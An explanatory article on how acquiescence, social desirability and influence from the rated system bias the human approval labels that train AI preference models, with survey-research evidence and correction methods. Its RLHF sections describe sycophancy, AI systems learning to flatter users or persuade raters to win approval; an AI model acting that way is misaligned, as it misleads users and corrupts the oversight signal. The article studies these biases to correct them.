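# Correcting approval bias in the human labels that train AI preference models

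## How approval labels train a preference model, and how bias gets in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Raters, who may be paid contractors or users clicking a thumbs-up button, read the system's responses and record their judgements, which are called approval labels. The developers then train a second model, the preference model (often called a reward model), to predict how people would judge a response that no rater has seen. Finally, they adjust the original system until its responses score well with the preference model.

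In the introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Developers rely on labels because nobody can write an exact formula for a good answer. It also helps, as Lambert points out, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

An approval label depends on the rater as well as on the response. A rater may click yes out of habit, give the answer that seems respectable, or favor a response because it flattered them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) call a preference label "a situated record of comparative judgment" and deny that it measures quality directly. Their paper, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, proposes a hypothesis without new data. Random influences would do little harm, because developers collect labels in bulk and random errors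 tend to cancel. But some of these influences aren't random, and whether those cancel depends partly on the format of the label.

### Label formats

Raters give labels in three main formats. They can give a yes or no to a single response, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer. They can score a single response on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. Or they can pick the better of two responses to the same prompt.

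Lambert says developers mostly train on choices and keep scores as supplementary information. But the formats overlap. Labelers making a choice commonly use a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. In its early work, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale, which has no room for a tie, then discarded the strength of the preference and trained on a plain A or B. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, turned scores into choices by pairing the highest-scoring response to a prompt with a randomly drawn lower-scoring one. A few training methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, work directly from yes-or-no labels.

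A choice is only ever relative. The winning response has to beat its rival, and if both are wrong the winner is still wrong.

Human labels are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, and a typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Many developers therefore also use labels from other AI models, though the proportions in the latest systems are unknown. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) concede in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that human labels may matter less as developers find other training signals, but maintain that preference data remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

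### From choices to a preference model

The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and sets the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B at

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the two responses have equal scores, each wins half the time. A lead of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring one a 62% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 101 and 100.

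Training a preference model means finding scores that fit the choices raters made. For each pair, write $y_w$ for the response the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one the rater rejected. The training procedure computes a penalty,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and changes the model's internal settings to make the average penalty smaller. If the model had given the chosen response a 62% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.47. If it had given that response only 38%, the penalty is 0.97. Over many pairs the model comes to give high scores to the sort of response raters choose, for whatever reason they choose it.

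The preference model then replaces the raters. The AI system writes responses, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the system towards responses that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the system drifts from its starting version, because the preference model learned from responses near that starting point and its scores are less trustworthy elsewhere. Another popular method, direct preference optimization, trains the system directly on the pairs, without a separate preference model. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula and the raters' choices, including any biases in those choices.

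### Approval as the training target

Ordinary RLHF uses approval as a proxy for quality, but some safety researchers have proposed making approval itself the target. In 2014, Paul Christiano described "approval-directed agents", AI systems that estimate how a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then take the action with the highest estimate. Christiano hoped this would make mistakes milder, because careless ratings from the overseer would mostly lead to mediocre work, while a system with a slightly wrong goal may work hard for the wrong thing.

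A more recent version, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), trains a system to maximise only the reward for its current step. All the foresight comes from an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. Training therefore doesn't reward an early step whose only purpose is to set up a later trick. The overseer's judgement can come from human preferences or scores, which are approval labels. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot stop a system from telling users what they want to hear within a single response, and that the system still has an incentive to make a human rater believe an action will turn out well. Biased labels are a more serious problem under this scheme than under ordinary RLHF, because approval is itself the goal rather than a measure of some separate quality.

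### Three distortions

Survey researchers have long studied *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree or say yes regardless of the question. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, list it among the more extreme departures from careful answering. An acquiescent rater asked "Is this response helpful?" clicks yes on good and bad responses alike.

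*Social desirability* is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. It acts late in the answering process, when respondents who have arrived at a true answer may edit it to avoid revealing something sensitive. A rater who laughed at a tasteless joke might still mark it down because approving of it would look bad.

The remaining distortion, *influence from the system being rated*, has no close parallel in a printed questionnaire. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trace it to two features of RLHF. The system under training writes the responses that raters compare, and a label records which response the rater preferred but not why. Whatever the system does that wins approval, for good reasons or bad, goes into its training data. The best-known result is sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering users when they should be corrected. It raises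 an open question, which Lambert mentions, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the replies.

### A model of one score

A simple equation helps to keep these apart:

**score = quality + rater offset + content-linked bias + noise**

Quality here means how well the response meets the standard the developers asked raters to apply. The rater offset is a constant amount that one rater adds to every score. It is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a severe one. Content-linked bias is extra approval for responses with a particular feature, such as agreement with the user or length. Noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next for no lasting reason, and it can be large. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

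*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published equation to this one, adapted from psychological testing and survey research. It models a label as the sum of a true value, the difficulty of the item, a stable tendency of the rater, and situational noise. The stable tendency corresponds to the rater offset. Item difficulty, like content-linked bias, belongs to the item being judged and can push many raters the same way, though that part of the equation is meant more for ambiguous items than for raters' taste for some feature.

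They also checked whether the parts exist in real labels, using a task in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another in 500 pairs of sentences. When they counted a label as an error if it departed from the consensus, the tendency to err varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on a log-odds scale), less between raters (0.30) and least between rounds of labelling (0.22). When they counted a label as an error only if the same rater later rejected it, the tendency varied far more between raters (1.19) than between items (0.05). So how much of the error belongs to the rater depends heavily on whose standard defines an error. The sizes may well differ for labels of approval, because these labels are about logic, where a shared right answer is at least plausible.

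The three distortions overlap in which terms of the equation they affect. Acquiescence is mostly rater offset, because the rater says yes regardless of the response. Social desirability is mostly content-linked, because only some responses affect how respectable the rater looks. Influence from the rated system usually works through content too, but a system that makes a good impression early in a conversation could raise the scores of all its later responses, which would act like an offset within that conversation.

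### What a comparison removes

Suppose one rater scores two responses, A and B. Write $q$ for quality, $o$ for the rater's offset, $c$ for content-linked bias and $e$ for noise:

$$s_A = q_A + o + c_A + e_A$$

$$s_B = q_B + o + c_B + e_B$$

Subtract one line from the other and the offset disappears:

$$s_A - s_B = (q_A - q_B) + (c_A - c_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

The content-linked bias disappears only if both responses have the same amount of it, so it remains when one response agrees with the user and the other doesn't.

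For example, suppose a user has stated something false. One response corrects the mistake and has a quality of 6.0 out of 10. The other agrees with the user and has a quality of 5.5. The rater is lenient, with an offset of +1, and adds a bonus of 0.8 to any response that agrees with the user. This example leaves out noise for now.

| Response | Quality | Rater offset | Bonus for agreement | Score |
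|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 6.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Agrees with the user | 5.5 | +1.0 | +0.8 | 7.3 |

The agreeing response gets the higher score even though it is worse. If the rater chooses between the two responses instead of scoring them, the offset cancels, but the agreeing response is still ahead by 0.3 points. Now suppose the choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with one point on the rater's scale equal to one unit in the formula. An unbiased rater would choose the correcting response 62% of the time, while this rater chooses it 43% of the time. A preference model that fits such choices well will learn to score agreement above correction, and the AI system trained against it will agree more.

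The choice format solves a problem that arises when different raters score different responses. Even without the agreement bonus, if a lenient rater (+1) scores only the agreeing response and a severe rater (−1) scores only the correcting one, the scores are 6.5 and 5.0. The worse response leads by 1.5 points only because of who rated it. Yes-or-no labels have the same weakness. If a rater gives a thumbs-up only to responses they score above 6.5, a response of quality 6.0 fails without the +1 offset and passes with it.

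Collecting more labels reduces noise but does not reduce a bias that raters share. In the example, a single rater picks the better response 43% of the time. If 101 such raters judge independently and the majority decides, the better response wins only about one time in fifteen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the general point about a different bias, the effect of long and distressing work on raters' judgement. They say that a shift in a common direction survives averaging even when raters work independently. The harm comes from the average bias across raters, because if some rewarded agreement and others punished it to the same degree, the effects would roughly cancel.

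The offset cancels only if it is the same for both responses, which fails if a rater stretches or squeezes the scale instead of shifting it. The subtraction also assumes that raters choose by comparing two scores they already have in mind, which people don't always do. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a classic finding from psychology in which people prefer A to B when they choose directly, yet give B the higher number when they rate the two on a scale. A harder problem is that the choice depends only on the combined gap in quality and content-linked bias, so separating the two requires information from another source.

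### Labelling as a form of survey response

Eckman and colleagues, two of whom come from survey research, argue that labelling is similar enough to answering a survey for that field's findings to apply. A labelling screen looks much like a web questionnaire, and raters go through the same steps as respondents: they understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement, and fit it to the available options. Each step can go wrong, and tired or bored people take shortcuts at all of them. Opinion questions are the most vulnerable, because people often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from whatever cues are nearby, and RLHF labels are opinions. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge some differences. Survey respondents mostly answer questions about themselves and stop when the questions run out, whereas raters repeatedly judge something outside themselves, often until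 they decide to quit. Surveys are also used to estimate a figure for a population, while labels are used to predict further labels. These differences don't seem to invalidate the analogy, but they do mean that a bias found in questionnaires is only a lead to investigate in labels. Survey researchers still treat it that way. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for the profession, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) list social desirability and acquiescence among the known problems of surveys and then ask whether labels show the same ones.

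## Agree–disagree questionnaires and the habit of saying yes

Researchers first noticed acquiescence in exams. In 1942 the psychologist Lee Cronbach studied true–false tests and found that some students consistently lean towards "true" when they don't know the answer. Samuel Messick, in the encyclopedia article *Response Sets*, explains why this damages a test. A student who knows half the answers and says "true" to everything else gets every true item right but only half of the false ones. Only the false items, then, distinguish this student from one who knows everything.

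Cronbach later grouped acquiescence with other "response sets", habits or passing moods that make people answer differently when the same content comes in a different form. By 1950 he was recommending three remedies: change the form of the question, rewrite the instructions, or score the habit separately and use that score as a correction.

Primi (2024), in *True or False Keying Direction and Acquiescence*, found much the same imbalance in a questionnaire on social and emotional skills. Half the statements on each skill were reversed, so agreeing with them indicated less of the skill. Scores from the reversed statements alone predicted results on a language and mathematics test almost twice as well as scores from the ordinary statements. Correcting for acquiescence narrowed this gap.

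### How large the effect is, and why people do it

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, averaged results from several kinds of experiment. Across ten studies, 52% of people agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. In another eight, 14% more people agreed with a statement than picked the same view when choosing between two. Krosnick estimates that the tendency to agree has an overall effect of about 10%, and reports similar evidence for yes/no and true/false questions. Even when there is no question, people told to guess which answers an experimenter is imagining guess "agree" much more often than "disagree".

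Psychologists have mostly explained this habit by personality, since some people are agreeable in every situation. Sociologists have pointed to deference, since respondents may assume that the researcher believes the statement and agree because the researcher has higher status. Krosnick favors a third explanation, low effort. People tend to test a statement by looking for reasons to accept it, and a tired or unmotivated person stops before reaching the reasons against it. Someone making even less effort may agree out of politeness without considering the statement.

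The evidence for low effort is the strongest of the three. Acquiescence is more common when questions are hard, when people are tired, when researchers encourage guessing, and over the telephone. It is also more common among people with weaker cognitive skills. Studies are about evenly split on whether it is linked to low social status, and its links with personality are weak. However, people who care less about a topic don't acquiesce more, which doesn't fit the low-effort account. Still, raters who judge hundreds of AI responses, some of them long and technical, work under several of the conditions that encourage acquiescence.

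The habit of saying yes is only moderately stable. A person's tendency to acquiesce correlates at about 0.75 with the same tendency a month later, but at only 0.35 after four years. Within one questionnaire, people also acquiesce more consistently across neighboring questions than across distant ones, so the tendency may partly reflect mood. A rater offset estimated from last year's labels could therefore be out of date.

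### Conspiracy beliefs under two wordings

Researchers usually measure belief in conspiracy theories by asking people whether they agree with one. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023, corrected in 2025) tested how much of the measured belief comes from this question format. They ran six surveys in the United States and China, with 53 questions about rumors, conspiracy theories and political facts, and wrote a reversed version of each. For example, respondents saw either "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" or "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump", chosen at random. Answering "true" to the first version or "false" to the second counts as believing the rumor, so without acquiescence both versions should give the same rate of belief.

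The original wording gave the higher rate on all but one of the 53 questions. Under that wording, 64% endorsed the claim that the FBI director had told Congress about new Hillary Clinton emails in October 2016, compared with 22% under the reversed wording. Support for a little violence to make sure votes are counted correctly was 24% under the original wording and 12% under the reversed one. Paying people for correct answers didn't solve the problem. The reversed wording also weakened the measured link between respondents' ideology and their belief in the most widely reported fake headlines by 45%.

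Hill and Roberts correct for this by assuming that yes-saying raises measured belief under one wording by the same amount $\delta$ as it lowers it under the other. If the true rate of belief is $b$, the two versions measure $b+\delta$ and $b-\delta$. Their average is $b$, and half their difference is $\delta$. For the FBI question, that gives a belief rate of 43% and an acquiescence effect of 21 points. Hill and Roberts say that nobody has tested the assumption and advise researchers to also report the two versions separately.

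It has been harder to establish who tends to say yes. A 2023 article reported more acquiescence among less educated people, as older studies had. But the survey company had recorded the education level of 14 respondents as −3105, and removing them reversed the relationship. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes an August 2025 rerun on the original platform and on a more carefully run panel. The average gap between wordings was about 12 points on the original platform and 5 on the better panel, where education made no difference. The likely cause was inattentive and fraudulent respondents, probably including some who lied about having a postgraduate degree, and attention checks didn't screen all of them out. Developers who buy labels from online workers may likewise find that acquiescence varies by supplier.

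### Balanced scales

Randomly assigned wordings give an average for a group. To correct one person's score, researchers use a balanced scale, in which each person answers equal numbers of ordinary and reversed statements.

Take a scale of trust in doctors with ten statements, each answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For five of them, such as "Doctors usually tell patients the truth", agreement shows trust. For the other five, such as "Doctors often hide their mistakes", agreement shows distrust. Write $t$ for a person's trust, measured from the midpoint of 3, and $a$ for the amount that yes-saying adds to every answer. Leaving out noise, the person's average answers to the trusting statements ($P$) and the distrusting statements ($N$) are

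$$P = 3 + t + a, \qquad N = 3 - t + a.$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the yes-saying, and adding them cancels the trust:

$$t = \frac{P - N}{2}, \qquad a = \frac{P + N}{2} - 3.$$

| Person | Trusting statements ($P$) | Distrusting statements ($N$) | Trust ($t$) | Yes-saying ($a$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.6 | 2.4 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 3.8 | 3.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

A questionnaire with only the trusting statements would put Ben ahead of Ana. The balanced scale shows that Ana trusts doctors more and that Ben's answers all run 0.4 points high. A shift of that size is realistic, since the standard deviation of the acquiescence index was 0.37 in the *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, a questionnaire for Brazilian public school students whose response scale also has a midpoint of 3.

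The same subtraction removes a rater's offset when a single rater compares two AI responses. Unlike a comparison, a balanced scale also measures the offset.

The algebra works only if yes-saying adds equally to both kinds of statement. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on a short personality questionnaire, calls this improbable, especially when the reversed statements contain a negation. Suppose Ben's yes-saying added 0.4 to the trusting statements but only 0.2 to the distrusting ones. $N$ would then be 2.8, and his calculated trust would be 0.5 instead of 0.4.

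Heavy yes-saying causes a different problem because it replaces answers instead of shifting them. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* (Nieto, Garrido and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with ten statements, half of them reversed, answered from 1 to 4. Two people have true totals of 14 and 36. If each agrees to some degree with the five statements they should have rejected, their totals become 24 and 26. The order is still right, but the gap between them shrinks from 22 points to 2.

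### A separate factor for yes-saying

With many people and many statements, researchers can estimate attitudes and yes-saying together. Nieto and colleagues describe the standard model, in which person $j$ gives statement $i$ the answer

$$y_{ij} = \mu_i + \lambda_i f_j + \zeta_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average answer to the statement, $f_j$ is the person's attitude, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the statement reflects the attitude, and it is negative for a reversed statement. The person's tendency to say yes, $\zeta_j$, has a loading of 1 on every answer, whether or not the statement is reversed. The model assumes that this tendency is unrelated to the attitude.

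*Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* stresses that the method makes sense only if some statements are reversed. If all of them were worded in the same direction and had a loading of 1 on the attitude, every answer would depend on $f_j + \zeta_j$, the sum of the attitude and the habit of saying yes, and no amount of data could show how much of the sum was attitude. A reversed statement makes it possible to separate the two, because the answer to it depends on $\zeta_j - f_j$.

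In *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, Aichholzer (2014) fitted a model of this kind to two German personality questionnaires. Yes-saying explained 2.8% of the variation in answers to one and 7.5% in answers to the other. Including yes-saying in the model also made the statements correspond more clearly to the five traits they were meant to measure.

A model that fits the answers better doesn't necessarily give better scores. Nieto and colleagues simulated people with known attitudes, corrupted some of their answers, and analysed the results with and without the extra factor. Adding the factor improved the fit but recovered the true attitudes no better. They saw the same pattern in data from 329 Chilean undergraduates. The estimated link between self-reported effort and grades was 0.38 without the factor and 0.37 with it. These scales were balanced, so ordinary scoring had probably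 already cancelled much of the yes-saying.

Elsewhere, the choice of correction matters a lot. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests on measures of dispositions such as populism and sexism. Acquiescence badly distorted the relationships between these measures and sometimes reversed their direction. The estimates also depended on whether the scale was balanced and which statistical model the analyst used.

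### Answer options that name the thing

A survey can also avoid asking for agreement. For example, it can ask people to rate their health from excellent to poor instead of asking whether they agree that "My overall health is excellent". In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005) argue that this spares people a step. To answer the agree–disagree version, people have to work out that the question is about how good their health is, judge their health, and then translate that judgement into a degree of agreement.

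Translating an opinion into "agree" or "disagree" can go wrong even for someone with no tendency to say yes. A person who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, or may be happy all the time and find "generally" too weak. Saris and colleagues imagine a man who indignantly disagrees that he likes his wife, because he loves her.

They compared the two formats in two surveys of the Dutch public and found the agree–disagree answers less reliable. Earlier comparisons had given mixed results. They also raise a good objection to their own proposal. If people acquiesce mainly when they have no opinion, they may just pick at random in the new format, whereas a balanced agree–disagree scale would at least show that they were saying yes to everything.

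Named options can introduce their own bias. Krosnick's review finds that when people read a list of options, any order effect favors those near the top. Forced choice, in which people choose between statements, removes the "agree" option.

### Is yes-saying a myth?

The strongest claims about response habits came from work on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true–false questionnaire that psychologists use to assess mental health. *Response Styles on the MMPI* analysed answers from psychiatric patients and college students and found two very large factors, which it identified as acquiescence and the wish to look good. An earlier study of prison inmates gave similar results.

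In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer replied that response styles were largely a myth. If yes-saying were a real trait, someone who scored high on one measure of it should score high on others. *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005), which takes the opposite side, concedes that different measures often correlate only weakly. Dicken (1967), in *'Acquiescence' in the MMPI*, also found that in the pool of statements from which psychologists built the questionnaire, content was closely tied to whether "true" or "false" was the scored answer. If most statements scored "true" describe symptoms, for instance, a patient who truthfully reports many symptoms will look like a yes-sayer.

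Defenders of the acquiescence explanation made some concessions about the MMPI but not about other tests. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* accepts that the bias isn't a major factor in the MMPI, but argues that it is one in scales of authoritarianism, whose statements are ambiguous and all worded in the same direction. On this view, people acquiesce when they are unsure. *Acquiescent Response Tendency* argues more cautiously that, because yes-saying has correlates of its own, any result from a scale worded in one direction has at least two possible explanations, and a researcher should rule one out.

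In Krosnick's averages, acquiescence on one set of agree–disagree questions correlates at 0.34 with acquiescence on a set about another topic. For yes/no questions, the correlation is 0.16. These correlations are too weak for yes-saying to be a single fixed trait, so Rorer's objection is a good reason not to correct someone's answers with a yes-saying score from unrelated questions. The objection doesn't undermine Hill and Roberts' experiment, because they compared randomly assigned groups, and the average effect of wording is real whether or not the same people say yes every time.

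Another objection is that people misread reversed statements. Saris and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrongly judged whether a statement was true or false 35% of the time when it contained "not", against 2% for plain statements. Negated questions were also less reliable in their own data. Nieto and colleagues show that carelessness, trouble with negations and acquiescence can all produce the same pattern of answers. Researchers can reduce the problem by reversing a statement's meaning without using "not", as in "I prefer to be alone" on an extraversion scale.

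Misreading doesn't easily explain Hill and Roberts' results, though. Suppose 20% of people believe a rumor and one in ten overlooks the "not" in the reversed wording. Most of those who overlook it are disbelievers, who answer "false" and so count as believers, raising measured belief to 26%. Hill and Roberts found lower belief under the reversed wording, including for unpopular views such as the one about violence. For a view that most people hold, misreading would lower the reversed figure and could account for part of the gap.

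### Two wordings for one approval label

To apply the method to approval labels, a developer could show the same response to two random groups of raters, asking one "Is this response acceptable?" and the other "Should this response be rejected?" If the questions are true opposites and raters show no acquiescence, the two rates of "yes" should add up to 100%. If 70% say yes to the first question and 40% to the second, the total is 110%. Half the surplus, 5 points, is the acquiescence effect, and subtracting it from 70% gives a corrected approval rate of 65%.

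Nobody appears to have published this experiment on preference labels.

If every response gained the same 5 points, the correction would change the approval rates but not the ranking of responses, but the gain may well differ between responses. People acquiesce more when a question is hard, so a long technical answer could gain more approval from acquiescence than a simple one. The bias would then depend on the response as well as the rater, and a preference model trained on yes-or-no labels would learn to favor answers that are hard to check. Using both wordings for each type of response would show whether this happens.

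The questions would need careful wording, because a rater who finds a response mediocre might say no to both, which would lower the total and hide some acquiescence. Options such as "correct", "partly correct" and "wrong" would avoid this problem. So would a choice between two responses, since neither answer is a "yes". Krosnick's review gives some further support for using choices. Rankings tend to be more reliable than ratings, because people making little effort can give everything the same rating. When researchers remove those people, ratings become as valid as rankings.

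### Yes-saying in language models

Developers now get some labels from language models, which might have learned the habit of saying yes from human text. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on nine tasks using legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of a question offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other versions were worded "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

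Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards the word "no", whatever a "no" answer means. Changing the neutral question to a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "void" by 31% to 203%. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Braun also discusses an earlier, smaller test by Tjuatja and colleagues, which found no consistent pattern in English.

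Braun's own counts don't support the "whatever it means" part. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of neutral "void" answers. All five models gave fewer "no" answers than neutral "valid" answers.

In the two-wording test, which gives a clearer result, each model answered 3,394 English questions twice, once with "Do you agree?" and once with "Do you disagree?" A consistent model would say yes to exactly one version of each question, for a total of 3,394 yeses.

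| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Total | Acquiescence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 | +13 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 | +10 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 | +14 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 | −1 point |

On this measure, four of the five models answer yes too often, and GPT-4o is close to neutral. Misreading could explain the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma. If a model sometimes read "disagree" as "agree" at random, its rate of yes answers to the "disagree" question would fall between its rates of yes and no answers to the "agree" question, as it does for those two models. For Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B, the rate is well above both, so random misreading alone doesn't explain it. Acquiescence can't fully explain the results either,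 because both wordings moved every model towards "void" compared with the neutral version. The neutral version always listed "valid" first, so the order of the options may have contributed.

Braun used one prompt for each wording, only legal texts, and models from 2024 and early 2025, so the effect sizes may not hold for the models that label data today. A developer could easily repeat the check by asking a model both wordings about every response, with no memory of its first answer. This would measure the model's yes-saying on each response for about twice the cost of labelling.

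## Personality questionnaires and answers given to look good

Balanced scales remove acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, but not social desirability, which depends on what each statement says. A person who says yes to everything will agree that they help strangers and also that they ignore people in need, whereas a person who wants to look good will agree with the first statement and deny the second.

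In the equations for a balanced scale, let $t$ now stand for a person's real kindness, keep $a$ for yes-saying, and add $w$, the amount by which the wish to look good moves each answer in the flattering direction. The average answers to the kind statements ($P$) and the unkind ones ($N$) become

$$P = 3 + t + a + w, \qquad N = 3 - t + a - w,$$

and the usual correction gives

$$\frac{P-N}{2} = t + w.$$

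The yes-saying cancels out, but the wish to look good remains in the score, mixed in with kindness. Suppose Carla's real kindness is +0.4 and she overstates it by 0.5. Her averages are 3.9 and 2.1, so her score is +0.9. Dan, whose real kindness is +0.9 and who answers frankly, has the same averages. Adding more questions of the same type won't distinguish them.

### Measuring the wish to look good

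In 1953 the psychologist Allen Edwards asked one group of college students how desirable various traits were, and another group which of the traits they had. The more desirable the first group rated a trait, the more students in the second group claimed it, and the correlation was very high. This doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, because most people may really be fairly friendly and honest.

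Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, studied how this pattern varies between people. In three modern questionnaires, the statements with the highest average ratings tended to be those that people with high scores on desirability scales rated especially highly (correlations of 0.22 to 0.51 across statements). They explain this by saying that the bias occurs only when the statement is flattering and the person wants to be flattered. In the equation above, $w$ would then be large for "I treat everyone with respect" and close to zero for a statement that nobody finds admirable or shameful.

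A simple remedy, then, might be to rewrite the statements in more neutral language. Bäckström and Björklund had 88 psychology undergraduates do this. The students' versions were less loaded, and the questionnaire still measured the same five traits about as reliably, though Bäckström and Björklund call the method "no miracle cure".

Other researchers have tried to measure the tendency itself. Edwards built a scale from 39 true–false questions in the MMPI, the mental health questionnaire at the center of the dispute over acquiescence. But a high score on such a scale could just mean that someone had few symptoms. Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published an alternative in 1960 that has much less to do with mental illness. Crowne (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that they wanted statements that were clearly good or bad and very likely to be true, or untrue, of most people.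 Someone who claims all the virtues and denies all the faults is therefore unlikely to be describing themselves accurately.

Crowne and Marlowe interpreted a high score on their 33 statements as a need for approval. In their experiments, high scorers were also more conforming, more cautious and easier to persuade. If the same is true of people who label AI responses, the raters most concerned with giving respectable answers may also be the easiest for an AI system to persuade.

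The psychologist Delroy Paulhus argued in 1984 that these scales mix two tendencies. *Impression management* is deliberate and aimed at other people, while *self-deception* is an honest but inflated view of oneself. His 40-item Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding scores them separately. One impression-management item is "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught". A typical self-deception item, quoted in *The Self-Report Method*, is "My first impressions about people are always right". According to Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*, later versions also separate claims of competence from claims of virtue, which makes four measures in all. The original distinction matters most for choosing a correction, because privacy can reduce impression management, but someone who sincerely believes the flattering answer will give it in private too.

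### Subtracting a desirability score

The traditional correction is to give people a desirability scale alongside the main questionnaire and adjust their answers. If $D$ is a person's desirability score, $\bar D$ is the average, and $b$ is the amount by which the main score rises with each point of $D$, then

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{score} - b\,(D - \bar D).$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and the average desirability score is 15. Carla scores 20, so her kindness score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, which is correct. Dan, who answers frankly, keeps his 0.9 if he scores 15. But if he truly doesn't gossip and obeys the law when nobody is watching, he may score 20 by telling the truth, and the correction then wrongly lowers his kindness score by 0.5.

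The main criticism of desirability scales is that they measure substance (what people are like) as well as style (how they present themselves). In *Social desirability scales*, McCrae and Costa (1983) tested whether using these scales to correct people's descriptions of themselves made them more accurate. They compared the self-descriptions of 215 adults with descriptions by their spouses. If the correction removed exaggeration, the two should have agreed better afterwards, but in most cases they agreed less. However, the test covered neuroticism, extraversion and openness, not kindness or honesty, and spouses may share a person's flattering view of themselves.

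Later work mostly supports McCrae and Costa. Connelly and Chang (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*, note that desirability scales have generally failed to make personality measures more valid. After comparing self-descriptions with other people's descriptions, they conclude that the scales measure some response style but more actual personality. Uziel (2010), in the review *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales*, finds impression-management scales unsatisfactory as measures of response style and interprets them instead as a sign of self-control around other people.

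Perinelli (2026), in *Substantive individual differences in social desirability*, followed 2,648 Dutch people for six years. Their rank order on social desirability barely changed, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 between years after allowing for measurement error. Perinelli takes this as evidence of a real trait, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a lasting habit of exaggerating would be just as stable.

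Behavior is a better test of social desirability scales than another questionnaire. In *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021) combined 41 samples totaling 8,980 people who had filled in a desirability scale and played games about sharing money, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give another. Lanz and colleagues reasoned that high scorers should give more if the scales measure real virtue and less if they measure faking. The correlation between scores and giving was 0.04. They conclude that the scales measure neither clearly, probably because they mix both, and advise researchers to stop using them.

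Their prediction about faking is questionable. If people who exaggerate are neither more nor less generous than everyone else, a scale that measured only exaggeration would not correlate with giving. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that high scorers are much kinder than against the idea that they exaggerate. The advice not to subtract the score still holds, because it is unclear what the score measures.

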